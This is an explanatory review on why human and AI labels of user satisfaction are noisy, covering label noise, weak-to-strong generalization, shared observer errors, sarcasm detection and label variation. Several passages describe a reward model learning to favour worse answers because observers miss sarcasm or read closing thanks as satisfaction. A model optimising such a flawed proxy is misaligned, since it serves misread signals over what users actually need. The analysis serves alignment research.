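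The network could recover because the wrong labels were spread across the other nine digits. Even in the worst of these cases, a picture of a 7 was labeled 7 about 20% of the time and each of the other digits only about 9% of the time, so the correct label was still the most common. Labels of satisfaction have much less room for error. When there are only two possible labels and half are wrong at random, the labels contain no information about who was satisfied. Even when a model can overcome random errors, it needs many more examples. Training on 60,000 digits with 80% of the labels wrong worked about as well as training on 1,000 with correct labels.

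Guan and colleagues mainly studied doctors who grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. A network trained on the doctors' average opinions matched 76% of the grades that three specialists had agreed on after discussion. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the test images were different from those the doctors had graded, but the network seems to have done better than a typical doctor.

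However, the doctors' disagreement was partly systematic. The researchers also trained a network to predict each doctor's grade separately and then give some doctors more weight than others, and it matched 79% of the specialists' grades. Keeping track of who gave which grade would not have helped if the doctors had differed only by chance.

### Estimating accuracy from human labels alone

A model can agree closely with labellers and still be inaccurate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows when a developer with only human labels can conclude that a model is more accurate than the average labeller. The method compares the highest accuracy the labellers could have with the lowest accuracy the model could have.

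Two labellers agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one labeller is right, the other is no less likely than usual to be right. Both are then right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, which leads to the bound

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between labellers).

Agreement here is the raw percentage, not corrected for chance. Two equally accurate labellers who agree on 75% of replies can each be right at most 87% of the time. In the earlier example, where kappa was 0.50 and agreement was 75%, the labellers were right 85% of the time, so this upper limit can be quite close to the true accuracy.

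Xu and colleagues estimate the model's minimum accuracy from its agreement with the labellers' pooled verdict, such as a majority vote. They assume that when the pooled verdict is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the verdict. If this minimum is above the maximum for people, the model is more accurate than the average labeller. A confidence score accounts for the limited number of test items.

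To check the assumptions, the researchers asked ten online workers which colour or shape was most common in pictures generated by computer, so the right answers were known. Both assumptions held. The researchers then applied the method to published results on three language tasks.

| Task | Most the average labeller could score | Least the best model could score | Confidence that the model is more accurate |
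|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Film reviews, five levels | 66.0% | 59.1% | None |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The five-level task most resembles scoring a user's satisfaction, and on that task the method could not show that any model was better than people. The models were not necessarily worse, since the true figures could lie well inside the bounds. The best models in the table date from 2020, and current ones might well pass.

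The assumption about the model is hard to defend if the model learned from the same kind of labels. If most labellers take sarcastic thanks at face value, for example, the model will usually make the same mistake, and a developer who follows the method may wrongly certify it. Xu and colleagues recommend testing the assumptions on a small set of items with known answers, but nobody has such a set for what users feel.

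### Weak teachers and strong students

Some researchers have studied the same question by replacing the human labellers with a weak AI model, on tasks where they know the right answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) began this work in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples, on which it made many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, only on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they trained a model of the student's size on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the comparison model.

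Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, including sentiment analysis, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their teachers and students trained on correct labels. Reward models, which had to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues improved on this in the language tasks by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they differed from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Reward models did better if they were first trained on the text of the conversations without preference labels, which added 10 to 20 percentage points. But the researchers could not explain why reward models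 had done so much worse to begin with.

Later theory has made it clearer why a student can beat its teacher at all. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, linked the student's improvement to the "misfit", which is how far its predictions differ from the teacher's labels after training. In the form that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives,

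student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.06 and ε is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.15. So the student improves by failing to copy some of what it was taught, provided that the remainder is small. It vanishes in an ideal case where the student's predictions equal an average over the teachers it might have had. The student then gets the benefit of a whole panel of labellers from just one.

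A student model trained on a teacher's labels copies the teacher's random errors where the two represent the data in the same way and can avoid them where their representations differ, according to research summarised in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026). In experiments with 12 pairs of language models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that students gained more when they had knowledge their teachers lacked. An AI judge often supplies the labels of users' feelings, so a reward model built from the same model family as the judge probably has less to gain than one built from a different family.

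A student can outperform its teacher without a built-in advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a case in which this happens even though both fit the same kind of linear model. The training has to be restrictive enough to exclude the teacher's errors, but not so restrictive that it excludes the correct pattern. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved that with plenty of data a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, and they observed that it can get worse if training goes on too long. Burns and colleagues had already found that when a reward model was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the training data was complete.

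A student can correct only some of its teacher's errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) separates the teacher's random error, which the student can filter out, from error caused by what the teacher cannot represent. The second kind limits how well the student can perform, and the student misses things it could have learned from correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites several studies in which students still performed worse than models trained on correct labels.

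*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) returned to reward models, using six public datasets of preferences between answers. Students with 8 billion parameters learned from teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion. With ordinary training, the student beat its teacher on new examples from the same dataset in 9 of 12 cases, and on average came within about one percentage point of a model trained on the datasets' original labels. This is far better than the 10% of the gap that Burns and colleagues reported recovering, but the teachers were much closer to their students in size, so the gap was smaller.

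Le and colleagues emphasise that the students did worse on datasets they had not trained on, where the average shortfall was 6.4 points. But they estimate that weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points, and that the rest would have arisen with the original labels too. Students still matched or beat their teachers in 23 of the 24 comparisons across datasets. Carrying preferences learned from one group of conversations over to another was a bigger obstacle here than noisy labels.

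### Errors that a model can predict

Guan and colleagues wrote that their result with the digits holds "provided the teacher's errors are random". For a model in training, an error is random if nothing in the input helps predict it.

Burns and colleagues tested how much this condition matters by comparing labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. They used science questions and a student that could see everything its teacher saw. When the labels contained the teacher's own mistakes, the student could learn to reproduce them, and it ended up hardly better than the teacher. When the researchers instead started with correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were just as inaccurate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the teacher's labels, the student did not reproduce the flips and ended up about as accurate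 as the teacher.

In another test, Burns and colleagues made the teacher's mistakes trivial to predict by adding its opinion to the end of each question. Students trained in the usual way, which had recovered about 20% of the gap on these tasks, now recovered almost none of it. Human mistakes may be closer to this extreme than a small AI model's mistakes, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong.

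More data doesn't necessarily help. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analysed a student model trained on the labels of a teacher that partly confuses what it should judge with an irrelevant feature, such as an animal with its usual background. If unusual cases are as common in the student's data as they were in the teacher's, the student always beats the teacher, given enough labels. If not, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited labels. This kind of mismatch might arise when an AI judge learns from conversations with little sarcasm and then labels the logs of a product whose users are often sarcastic.

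*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) lists three possible sources of labelling error: ambiguous items, the habits of particular labellers, and changes in a labeller from one moment to the next. Only the last is clearly random in the sense needed for errors to average out. A tired labeller may misread any reply, but ambiguity is a property of the reply, and habits tend to affect the same kinds of reply repeatedly.

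Misread sarcasm can bias a reward model even if its input leaves out the user's follow-up message, because users are probably more sarcastic after a bad answer, and the input includes the answer. Suppose a broken repair leaves 80% of users dissatisfied, and labellers miss the 35% of them who reply with sarcastic thanks. A vague explanation leaves 60% dissatisfied, but these users complain openly, and labellers miss only 5% of them. If labellers make no other mistakes, they mark 52% of users as dissatisfied after the broken repair and 57% after the vague explanation, so the reward model learns to score the broken repair higher.

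Labelling a million more replies would only make the model surer of this ranking.

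## The view that observers agree on the wrong thing

The most pessimistic view of modest agreement is that observers often make the same errors, like the missed sarcasm, because they read the same words with the same conventions. If so, the main limit is validity, meaning whether the labels match what users feel. Anything that makes observers more alike would then raise agreement, even if it doesn't make their labels more accurate.

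### Splitting a label into three parts

Suppose several observers score how satisfied the user seems in each reply. Each score has three parts:

label = true state + shared error + independent error.

The true state is how satisfied the user is. The shared error is the same for every observer of that reply, while the independent error varies from one observer to another. If the three parts are uncorrelated, the variance of the labels is the sum of their variances, V_T + V_S + V_E. The formulas are simplest in units that make this sum 1.

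Two observers who score the same reply have the true state and the shared error in common, so

correlation between observers = V_T + V_S.

Averaging the scores of *k* observers shrinks the variance of the independent error to V_E / *k*, but leaves the shared error as it was. The covariance between the average and the true state is V_T. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

correlation with the true state = √(V_T / (V_T + V_S + V_E / *k*)).

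With unlimited observers the last term vanishes, which leaves

limit = √(V_T / (V_T + V_S)).

Agreement therefore depends on the sum of V_T and V_S, while the limit depends on how that sum divides between them. Suppose a company first lets its observers use their own judgement, then gives them a rulebook that requires them to count any expression of thanks as satisfaction. The following hypothetical numbers show what the effect might be.

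| | Own judgement | Rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the true state | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Variance from shared error | 0 | 0.3 |
| Variance from independent error | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Correlation between two observers | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One observer's correlation with the true state | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of the average of 5 observers with the true state | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Correlation of the average of 25 observers with the true state | 0.97 | 0.70 |
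| Limit with unlimited observers | 1 | 0.71 |

The rulebook makes the labels worse, even though it raises agreement from 0.4 to 0.6, which most developers would take for an improvement. The labels are slightly worse with one observer per reply and much worse with 25. Some rules help, such as a rule to check whether the test passed, but developers can't tell the helpful rules from the harmful ones from agreement alone.

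Tests on the rulebook labels would hide the problem. A model that predicted each user's satisfaction perfectly would correlate with a new observer's scores at only 0.55, while a model that had also learned the observers' shared error would reach 0.77.

To separate V_T from V_S, a developer needs evidence about the user's state that doesn't come from observers, which usually means self-reports. If one observer's scores correlate with accurate self-reports at *c*, Spearman's attenuation formula gives the limit as *c* divided by the square root of the agreement between observers. For the rulebook labels, that is 0.55 / √0.6, or 0.71. Self-reports also contain errors, which lower *c* and make the estimated limit too low.

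### Thanks without gratitude

Labat and colleagues' customer-service study collected self-reports as well as observer labels. After the experiment, participants reread their first conversation with the supposed chatbot and marked what they had felt at each message. Across all the emotions, the observers' alpha with one another was 0.61, but their average alpha with the participants was only 0.21.

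Treating these alphas as correlations, which is only roughly right, gives a limit of 0.21 / √0.61, or about 0.27. Random error in the self-reports could account for part of the gap, but hardly all of it. For there to be no shared error, the self-reports would have to be almost pure noise, with a reliability of about 0.07.

Gratitude shows the problem most clearly, because the observers agreed on it almost perfectly. Labat and colleagues found that, among cases where the customer or an observer marked gratitude, both marked it in 28% and only the observer did in 56%. So when an observer saw gratitude, the customer reported feeling it about one time in three.

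A reward model trained on such labels could learn to favour the wrong answers. The operators who played the chatbot sometimes referred customers elsewhere for help, for instance to a human colleague. These referrals were one of only two kinds of reply that customers answered with apparent gratitude more often than with a neutral message. Labat and colleagues note that the thanks may simply have marked the end of the conversation. If so, a model that treated the thanks as a sign of satisfaction would learn to refer customers elsewhere.

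Observers also missed feelings that customers reported. In more than 70% of the cases of relief, fear and admiration, only the customer marked the feeling. Annoyance matters more for a reward model, and the customer and observer both marked it in only 15% of the cases where either did.

But the study probably overstates the gap. The customers were acting out assigned problems, and someone pretending that an airline has lost their luggage can write an angry message without being angry. Some of the mismatch also comes from observers and customers using the word "desire" differently. Observers often marked it when a customer asked for something, but in 91% of the cases marked "desire", the customer had not marked it. This is more a disagreement about whether wanting a refund is an emotion than a misreading of the customer.

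### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Observers disagree with one another about sarcasm and also make the same mistakes. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it without sarcasm. A linguist then removed the tweets whose explanations were unclear. In one of the remaining tweets, a user thanked an author for "being so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the author had berated them in front of a large audience, which a reader of the tweet could not have known.

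Three observers labelled part of the collection, and the researchers took the majority's view as the perceived label.

| | Perceived as sarcastic | Perceived as not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended as sarcastic** | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| **Not intended as sarcastic** | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| **Total** | 111 | 348 | 459 |

The majority missed 26 (30%) of the 87 sarcastic tweets, and 50 (45%) of the 111 tweets it labeled sarcastic were sincere. Perceived and intended labels match on 83% of the tweets, compared with 66% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.51.

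The majority label agreed with the writer's intention more than any two observers, whose pairwise kappas ranged from 0.36 to 0.39, agreed with each other. Pooling the labels therefore removed some error, as those who treat the errors as random would expect.

Taking the majority label removed much less error than it would have if the observers' errors had been independent. Suppose the three observers had been equally accurate, had found all the tweets equally hard and had shared no mistakes. With the same agreement between observers, the majority's kappa with the writers would have been about 0.80. The majority would have missed about 4 of the 87 sarcastic tweets instead of 26, and labeled about 27 sincere tweets as sarcastic instead of 50.

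If we again treat the kappas as correlations, roughly 16% of the variance in an observer's labels comes from the writer's intention, 21% from error that observers share, and 63% from independent error. One observer's labels would then correlate with intention at about 0.4, the majority label of three observers at just over 0.5, and the average of an unlimited number at about 0.65. More observers would therefore help, but even an unlimited number would leave a large gap between the labels and the writer's intention.

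To reduce noise, Oprea and Magdy chose observers who shared a country and a gender, because earlier research had found that people's ideas of sarcasm vary with both. Similar observers probably do agree more, but they are also more likely to misread the same tweets, so some errors that would have been independent in a mixed group may have been shared in this one.

The 45% figure depends on how common sarcasm is. About a fifth of these tweets were sarcastic, because the researchers had asked for sarcastic ones. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 users who thank an assistant are being sarcastic, and observers make mistakes at the same rates as in the table. The observers would catch 35 of the 50 but also label 128 sincere users as sarcastic, so nearly four in five of their "sarcastic" labels would be wrong. A developer who told observers to watch for sarcasm could penalise many good answers.

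Other evidence comes from tweets whose writers added a hashtag such as #sarcasm. An earlier research team removed the hashtags and asked observers to label the tweets. Oprea and Magdy checked 831 of these tweets and found that observers had labelled 58% of them non-sarcastic. This figure probably exaggerates how often observers miss sarcasm, because people may add a hashtag when they expect readers to miss the sarcasm without it. A few of the tweets also use the hashtag to name their topic, as in a complaint about sarcasm.

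A model might do better than observers by using information they lack. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) tried to predict whether a tweet was sarcastic using only the writer's earlier tweets. On about 27,000 tweets, their best model predicted the writers' own hashtags with an F1 score of 0.92. Always answering "sarcastic" would have scored about 0.72, so the earlier tweets were quite informative.

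On a smaller set of 701 tweets, the model's best F1 was 0.55 for predicting observers' labels and 0.83 for predicting hashtags. The researchers concluded that a writer's history predicts intention but not how others perceive it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because 58% of the tweets had a hashtag while observers called only 27% sarcastic. Always answering "sarcastic" would have scored about 0.73 on the hashtags and 0.43 on the observers' labels, so the model beat that strategy by about 0.1 in both cases.

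### Whether AI judges avoid the mistakes

An AI judge has been trained on far more text than any person has read and doesn't get tired, so it might make fewer independent errors. Errors that observers share are harder for it to avoid, because it learned from people's writing and has only the information that observers have.

Li and colleagues' study of social-media posts supports both points. For each post, they recruited three observers who matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. They also had five AI models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label the posts. The table shows how well each group's majority label matched the writers' own labels, using F1 scores averaged over the emotions.

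| | F1, 28 labels | F1, 7 broader labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Observers similar to the writer | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Observers different from the writer | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The models' advantage over people was small compared with the errors the models still made. The models also agreed with each other more often. On average, all five gave the same answer about whether a post expressed a given emotion in 84% of cases, while all six people did so in 70%. Part of this difference arises because five judges have fewer chances to disagree than six. Even so, a developer who saw only the models' agreement would probably overestimate how well they had read the writers.

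Li and colleagues merged similar emotions into broader labels to test whether observers were merely confusing one with another. Scores rose but stayed far from perfect, and the researchers conclude that observers often chose emotions substantially different from the writer's.

Many of the worst mismatches were posts with emotional wording whose writers said they had expressed no emotion. The writers marked 6.3% of the posts as neutral, while the models' majority label was neutral for only 0.1%. Other posts had wording that showed little of what the writer felt. One writer introduced a pet dove in two short sentences and reported love, excitement and optimism. Some of the writers' labels may have been careless. The researchers judged that 9.2% of them had no reasonable support in the post, but kept them in the analysis.

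Observers similar to the writer have an advantage, which suggests that some shared errors are specific to a social group. A more varied panel might disagree more, but averaging its labels could remove more of that error. Telling the AI models the writer's age group, gender and race made almost no practical difference. AI judges may also share errors of their own, such as a bias towards positive verdicts.

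The same gap appears in speech. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcasts and tested them on two other collections of recordings, MuSE and IEMOCAP. The ratings covered valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited). Of the two, valence is closer to satisfaction. In MuSE, people spoke for about two minutes in their own words and then rated how they felt. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and later rated themselves while watching the recordings. The table gives concordance correlation coefficients (CCCs). The valence figures come from two models that used transcripts, and the activation figures come from one that used audio.

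| | MuSE | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Valence: models and observers | 0.62–0.64 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Valence: models and speakers | 0.31–0.32 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Valence: observers and speakers | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Activation: model and observers | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Activation: model and speakers | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Activation: observers and speakers | −0.18 | 0.56 |

In MuSE, the models matched observers about twice as well as they matched the speakers. They had learned the observers' view, and they tracked the speakers' feelings almost as well as the observers did (just over 0.3, compared with 0.35). On activation, observers and speakers did not agree at all. A person can sound calm while feeling agitated, and the voices in these recordings gave no usable sign of that agitation.

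Part of the gap could arise because observers rated segments of about 12 seconds, while speakers gave one rating for the whole monologue. But when the researchers averaged the observers' valence ratings over each monologue, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) with the speakers' ratings rose only from 0.30 to 0.35.

The gap between self-reports and observer labels almost disappears in IEMOCAP. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is probably because the actors rated themselves from the recordings, which put them in much the same position as an observer. Another possible explanation is that actors try to make emotions visible. Under either explanation, self-reports and observer labels can match closely because of how researchers collected the data, which complicates using self-reports as the standard.

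Models predicted speakers' own valence ratings much more accurately when the speakers talked about something that mattered to them. The researchers had an AI model score each recording from 1 to 5 for personal significance. The best model's CCC with the speakers' ratings was 0.8 in MuSE and 0.7 in IEMOCAP for recordings with the top score, but near zero for MuSE recordings with the two lowest scores. If this holds for AI assistants, a reward model's estimates might be quite accurate for a user who has just lost a week's work, but almost uninformative for mild reactions to routine answers.

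El-Tawil and colleagues checked whether significance measured the same thing as valence and found almost no correlation between the two. But there could still be a simpler explanation, which is that significant recordings include both the happiest and the most miserable speakers. That would leave the correlation near zero but spread the ratings more widely, and a wider spread raises the CCC even if the model's errors stay the same size. The significance scores came from an AI model, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand, for obvious errors.

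### Why people misread one another

Psychologists studied these errors long before anyone trained reward models on them. William Ickes, at the University of Texas at Arlington, developed a method for measuring what he called empathic accuracy. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Their partner watches the same recording and guesses what they wrote at each stop. Independent judges score how closely the guesses match what was written.

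In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said strangers average about 20 out of 100 and close friends about 30. People who know only the general theme of a conversation get about 5, and hardly anyone scores above 60. Even partners don't always do better than strangers. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men scored about 20% when guessing their partner's thoughts.

In *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) had 197 students guess the thoughts and feelings of people in 16 short clips. The students scored an average of 6.87 out of 32 points, or 21%. Words helped them most, followed by tone of voice, while facial expressions and gestures helped least. People who label typed conversations therefore have the most useful cue, but students who had only a transcript did worse than those who could hear the speakers.

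These low scores don't show that observers are equally bad at judging satisfaction. Ickes's method asks observers to infer the content of someone's thought, which is much harder than deciding whether that person is pleased. For example, one person in Hall and Schmid Mast's clips had written "BORED!", and a student who guessed that the person was calm and just listening received only half the points. Another method asks observers to track how positive or negative someone feels from moment to moment, which is closer to what a reward model needs. In *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (2024), Hodges, Kezer and colleagues cite the one study they knew of that compared scores on the two methods, which found no correlation between them.

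Hiring better observers may not help much either. Hodges and colleagues found only limited evidence that some people are consistently better than others at inferring thoughts and feelings. Feedback is one of the few things that may improve accuracy, and Ickes told Bye that a single feedback session raised scores for a particular person by about 10%. But people who label users' reactions rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them what the users felt.

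*Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) found in five experiments that people overestimate how well they convey tone in writing. A writer who means a sentence sarcastically "hears" it that way and has trouble imagining how it reads to someone else. The programmer who types "great, thanks a lot" may therefore see no need to add "that was sarcasm". None of the sarcastic tweets in the iSarcasm collection had a #sarcasm tag or similar label. Conversations with an assistant do have an advantage over isolated messages, because an observer can scroll up and see that the repair failed.

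Psychologists have had a similar argument about faces, which matters for assistants that use a camera. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued in 2019 that people cannot reliably infer emotions from facial movements alone. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. They portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency, and observers judged the faces differently once they knew the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania read emotions in faces as a universal code would predict. If people learn from their culture what a scowl means, observers from one culture could all agree on what a scowling person feels and be wrong.

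Some researchers think faces are more informative than this. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) propose in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* that facial movements reflect how a person evaluates an event, for example as pleasant or unpleasant, and that observers infer this evaluation first and then the emotion. If so, a face could show that a user dislikes an answer without showing whether the user is angry or disappointed, which might be enough for a reward model. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the question of how informative faces are as still open.

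Shared assumptions can also make observers more accurate. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, asked 326 White American students to infer the thoughts of Middle Eastern men from filmed interviews. They predicted that students who relied on stereotypes would be less accurate, but found that these students were more accurate. They suggest the stereotypes may have been less negative than they had expected. An earlier study of new mothers found the same pattern, because observers' stereotypes about them were largely correct.

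Observers share both knowledge and errors, and both can come from the same belief. For example, most programmers are annoyed when a repair breaks something else. Observers who assume this will usually be right to read "great, thanks a lot" as sarcastic after such a repair, but they will all misread a programmer who means it.

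## The view that disagreement is information

Some researchers deny that every text has a correct label, and an observer can't be wrong about the label of a text that doesn't have one. If six people read the reply "great, thanks a lot" as sarcasm and four read it as sincere thanks, these researchers treat the split as information about the reply, which a majority vote discards.

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement between annotators "is not noise but signal". They asked crowd workers how pairs of terms in medical sentences were related. The workers agreed completely about a sentence that described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that described how DDT was used during the war, when antibiotics were scarce, against the insects that spread typhus. Some thought it meant that antibiotics treat typhus, and others that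 they prevent it. The disagreement showed that the second sentence was vague, so a model should give more weight to the first.

Proponents of this view also distrust detailed guidelines, which they say are "perfuming the agreement scores" by forcing workers to choose labels they don't believe in. The rule that any thanks counts as satisfaction would be an example. But they accept that disagreement can also come from poor work, so they flag workers who regularly disagree with the majority and rarely agree with anyone else.

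### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

If disagreement were only noise, ratings of the same item would scatter around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), using about 500 sentence pairs. For each pair, they asked 50 people to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was, on a sliding scale from −50 to 50. Removing unreliable raters left an average of 39 ratings per pair.

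They set aside ten ratings from each pair and fitted two models to the rest, one a single bell curve and the other able to combine several. For 20% of the pairs, the second model had a substantial second peak, and where the two models differed, the second usually predicted the ten unseen ratings better. Readers of these pairs fell into two camps, and new readers split the same way. Most pairs, however, had a single consensus.

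In a further experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 when they saw single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with whole paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski caution that long texts are tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. The pattern also may not hold for conversation logs.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the labellers cannot all be right. In one of Plank's examples, a person asked whether everything is OK answers that they are just mad at their agent, which readers could reasonably take as a yes or a no.

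Plank acknowledges that nobody has a settled way to separate variation from error. According to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), most researchers treat differences between labels as either signal or noise, but the paper itself avoids choosing in advance. A medical study supports that caution. In *Let's agree to disagree* (2019), Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues had six trained raters classify small lesions in brain scans, and built a model that predicted each rater separately. The model showed that two of the raters were inconsistent, and it predicted the consensus better without them. Both had been through clinical retraining, which may have changed their standards partway.

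### What a majority vote discards

Take a reply that 60% of observers call annoyed and 40% call neutral. A model reads it and gives a probability *p* that the label is "annoyed". Developers usually train such models to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model puts less probability on the labels it is given. If *q* is the share of "annoyed" in the training label, then

loss = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

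A majority vote turns the 60% into "annoyed", so *q* is 1, while a distributional label, often called a soft label, keeps *q* at 0.6.

| Model's prediction | Loss under majority vote | Loss under distributional label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Infinite |

The model's best prediction is 1.0 under majority vote and 0.6 under the distributional label. Predicting 0.6 still leaves a loss of 0.67 under the distributional label, which no prediction can remove because the observers disagree. Predicting 1.0 makes the loss infinite because it gives zero probability to a label that 40% of observers chose. Squared error penalises certainty less, but it is also lowest at 0.6. Averaged over the observers' individual labels, it is 0.24 for predicting 0.6 and 0.40 for predicting 1.0.

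Training on distributional labels needs no special method. If ten observers label the reply and the developer enters their answers as ten separate training examples, the average loss is the same as in the right-hand column. Even with one observer per reply, a model trained on many similar replies will learn to predict about 0.6.

Majority voting pulls the model's estimate away from the share of observers who chose a label, and larger panels pull it further. If each observer independently labels a certain kind of reply "annoyed" 60% of the time, the majority label will be "annoyed" 65% of the time with a panel of three, 68% with five, and about 85% with 25.

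Replacing individual labels with a majority vote can change which answer a reward model scores higher. Suppose 60% of observers think each reaction to answer A looks annoyed, while 70% of the reactions to answer B look annoyed to everyone and the other 30% to nobody. If we count individual labels, A seems to annoy 60% of users and B 70%, so A scores higher. If a panel of 25 observers votes on each reaction, A seems to annoy about 85% of users and B still 70%, so B scores higher.

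Models trained on single labels do not automatically learn the spread of opinion. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the probabilities from BERT, trained on the usual consensus labels, with the spread of their raters' answers. Even on text pairs where BERT chose the most popular label, the mismatch was 0.37, compared with 0.03 expected from chance alone. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a task about how neighbouring passages are connected. Training on the full distribution of labels fixed much of it and also improved predictions of the single best label.

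The latest contest for such methods included sarcasm. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 7,000 short replies to imagined situations. Four to six observers rated each reply from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6, and entrants had to predict how the ratings would be distributed. The score was how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones, in points on the scale. The best system scored 0.75, compared with 1.17 for predicting the most common distribution for every reply.

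### Modelling each labeller

A distribution shows how many observers chose each label but not who they were. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that this can make majority labels inconsistent. If different people judge two posts containing the same insult, the majority may label one post as hate speech but not the other, even though every labeller was consistent.

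Their solution was a version of BERT with a separate output for each labeller. All the outputs share the same representation of the text, so what the model learns from other labellers helps it predict the labels of someone who saw few posts. On 27,665 social-media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, they took a vote among the predicted labels. The result matched the real majority with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. The model with separate outputs took only about two minutes longer to train.

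The model with separate outputs had more trouble with emotions. On six emotions from the Reddit comments that Demszky and colleagues collected, it did better on joy and sadness and worse on the other four. Some of the 82 raters had labelled fewer than 100 comments, and some had no examples of a given emotion. When the researchers kept only the 53 most active raters, the model did better on four of the six emotions, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. It was more clearly useful for predicting where people would disagree. For every emotion except joy, the spread of its predicted labels matched real disagreement more closely than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

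Leonardelli and colleagues' contest also asked entrants to predict individual ratings. The winning system gave a language model examples of each person's earlier ratings, which helped far more than giving it the person's age or gender. On sarcasm, its average error was about 16% of the scale, compared with 24% for a baseline that always guessed the most common rating. On irony, it was wrong 29% of the time, compared with 32% for that baseline, and no other entrant did significantly better than the baseline. Every labeller in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest did not show how well these systems would predict a new labeller's ratings.

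When each person has labelled too little to be modelled separately, a possible compromise is to group labellers who tend to agree, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does. Neither approach helps much when a developer uses one AI judge for every reply, because there are no individual labellers to tell apart.

### Reward models with more than one number

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what a reward model's single score means when the labels depend on "hidden context", which is information missing from the model's input, such as who gave the labels. In their example, a company trains an assistant to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out.

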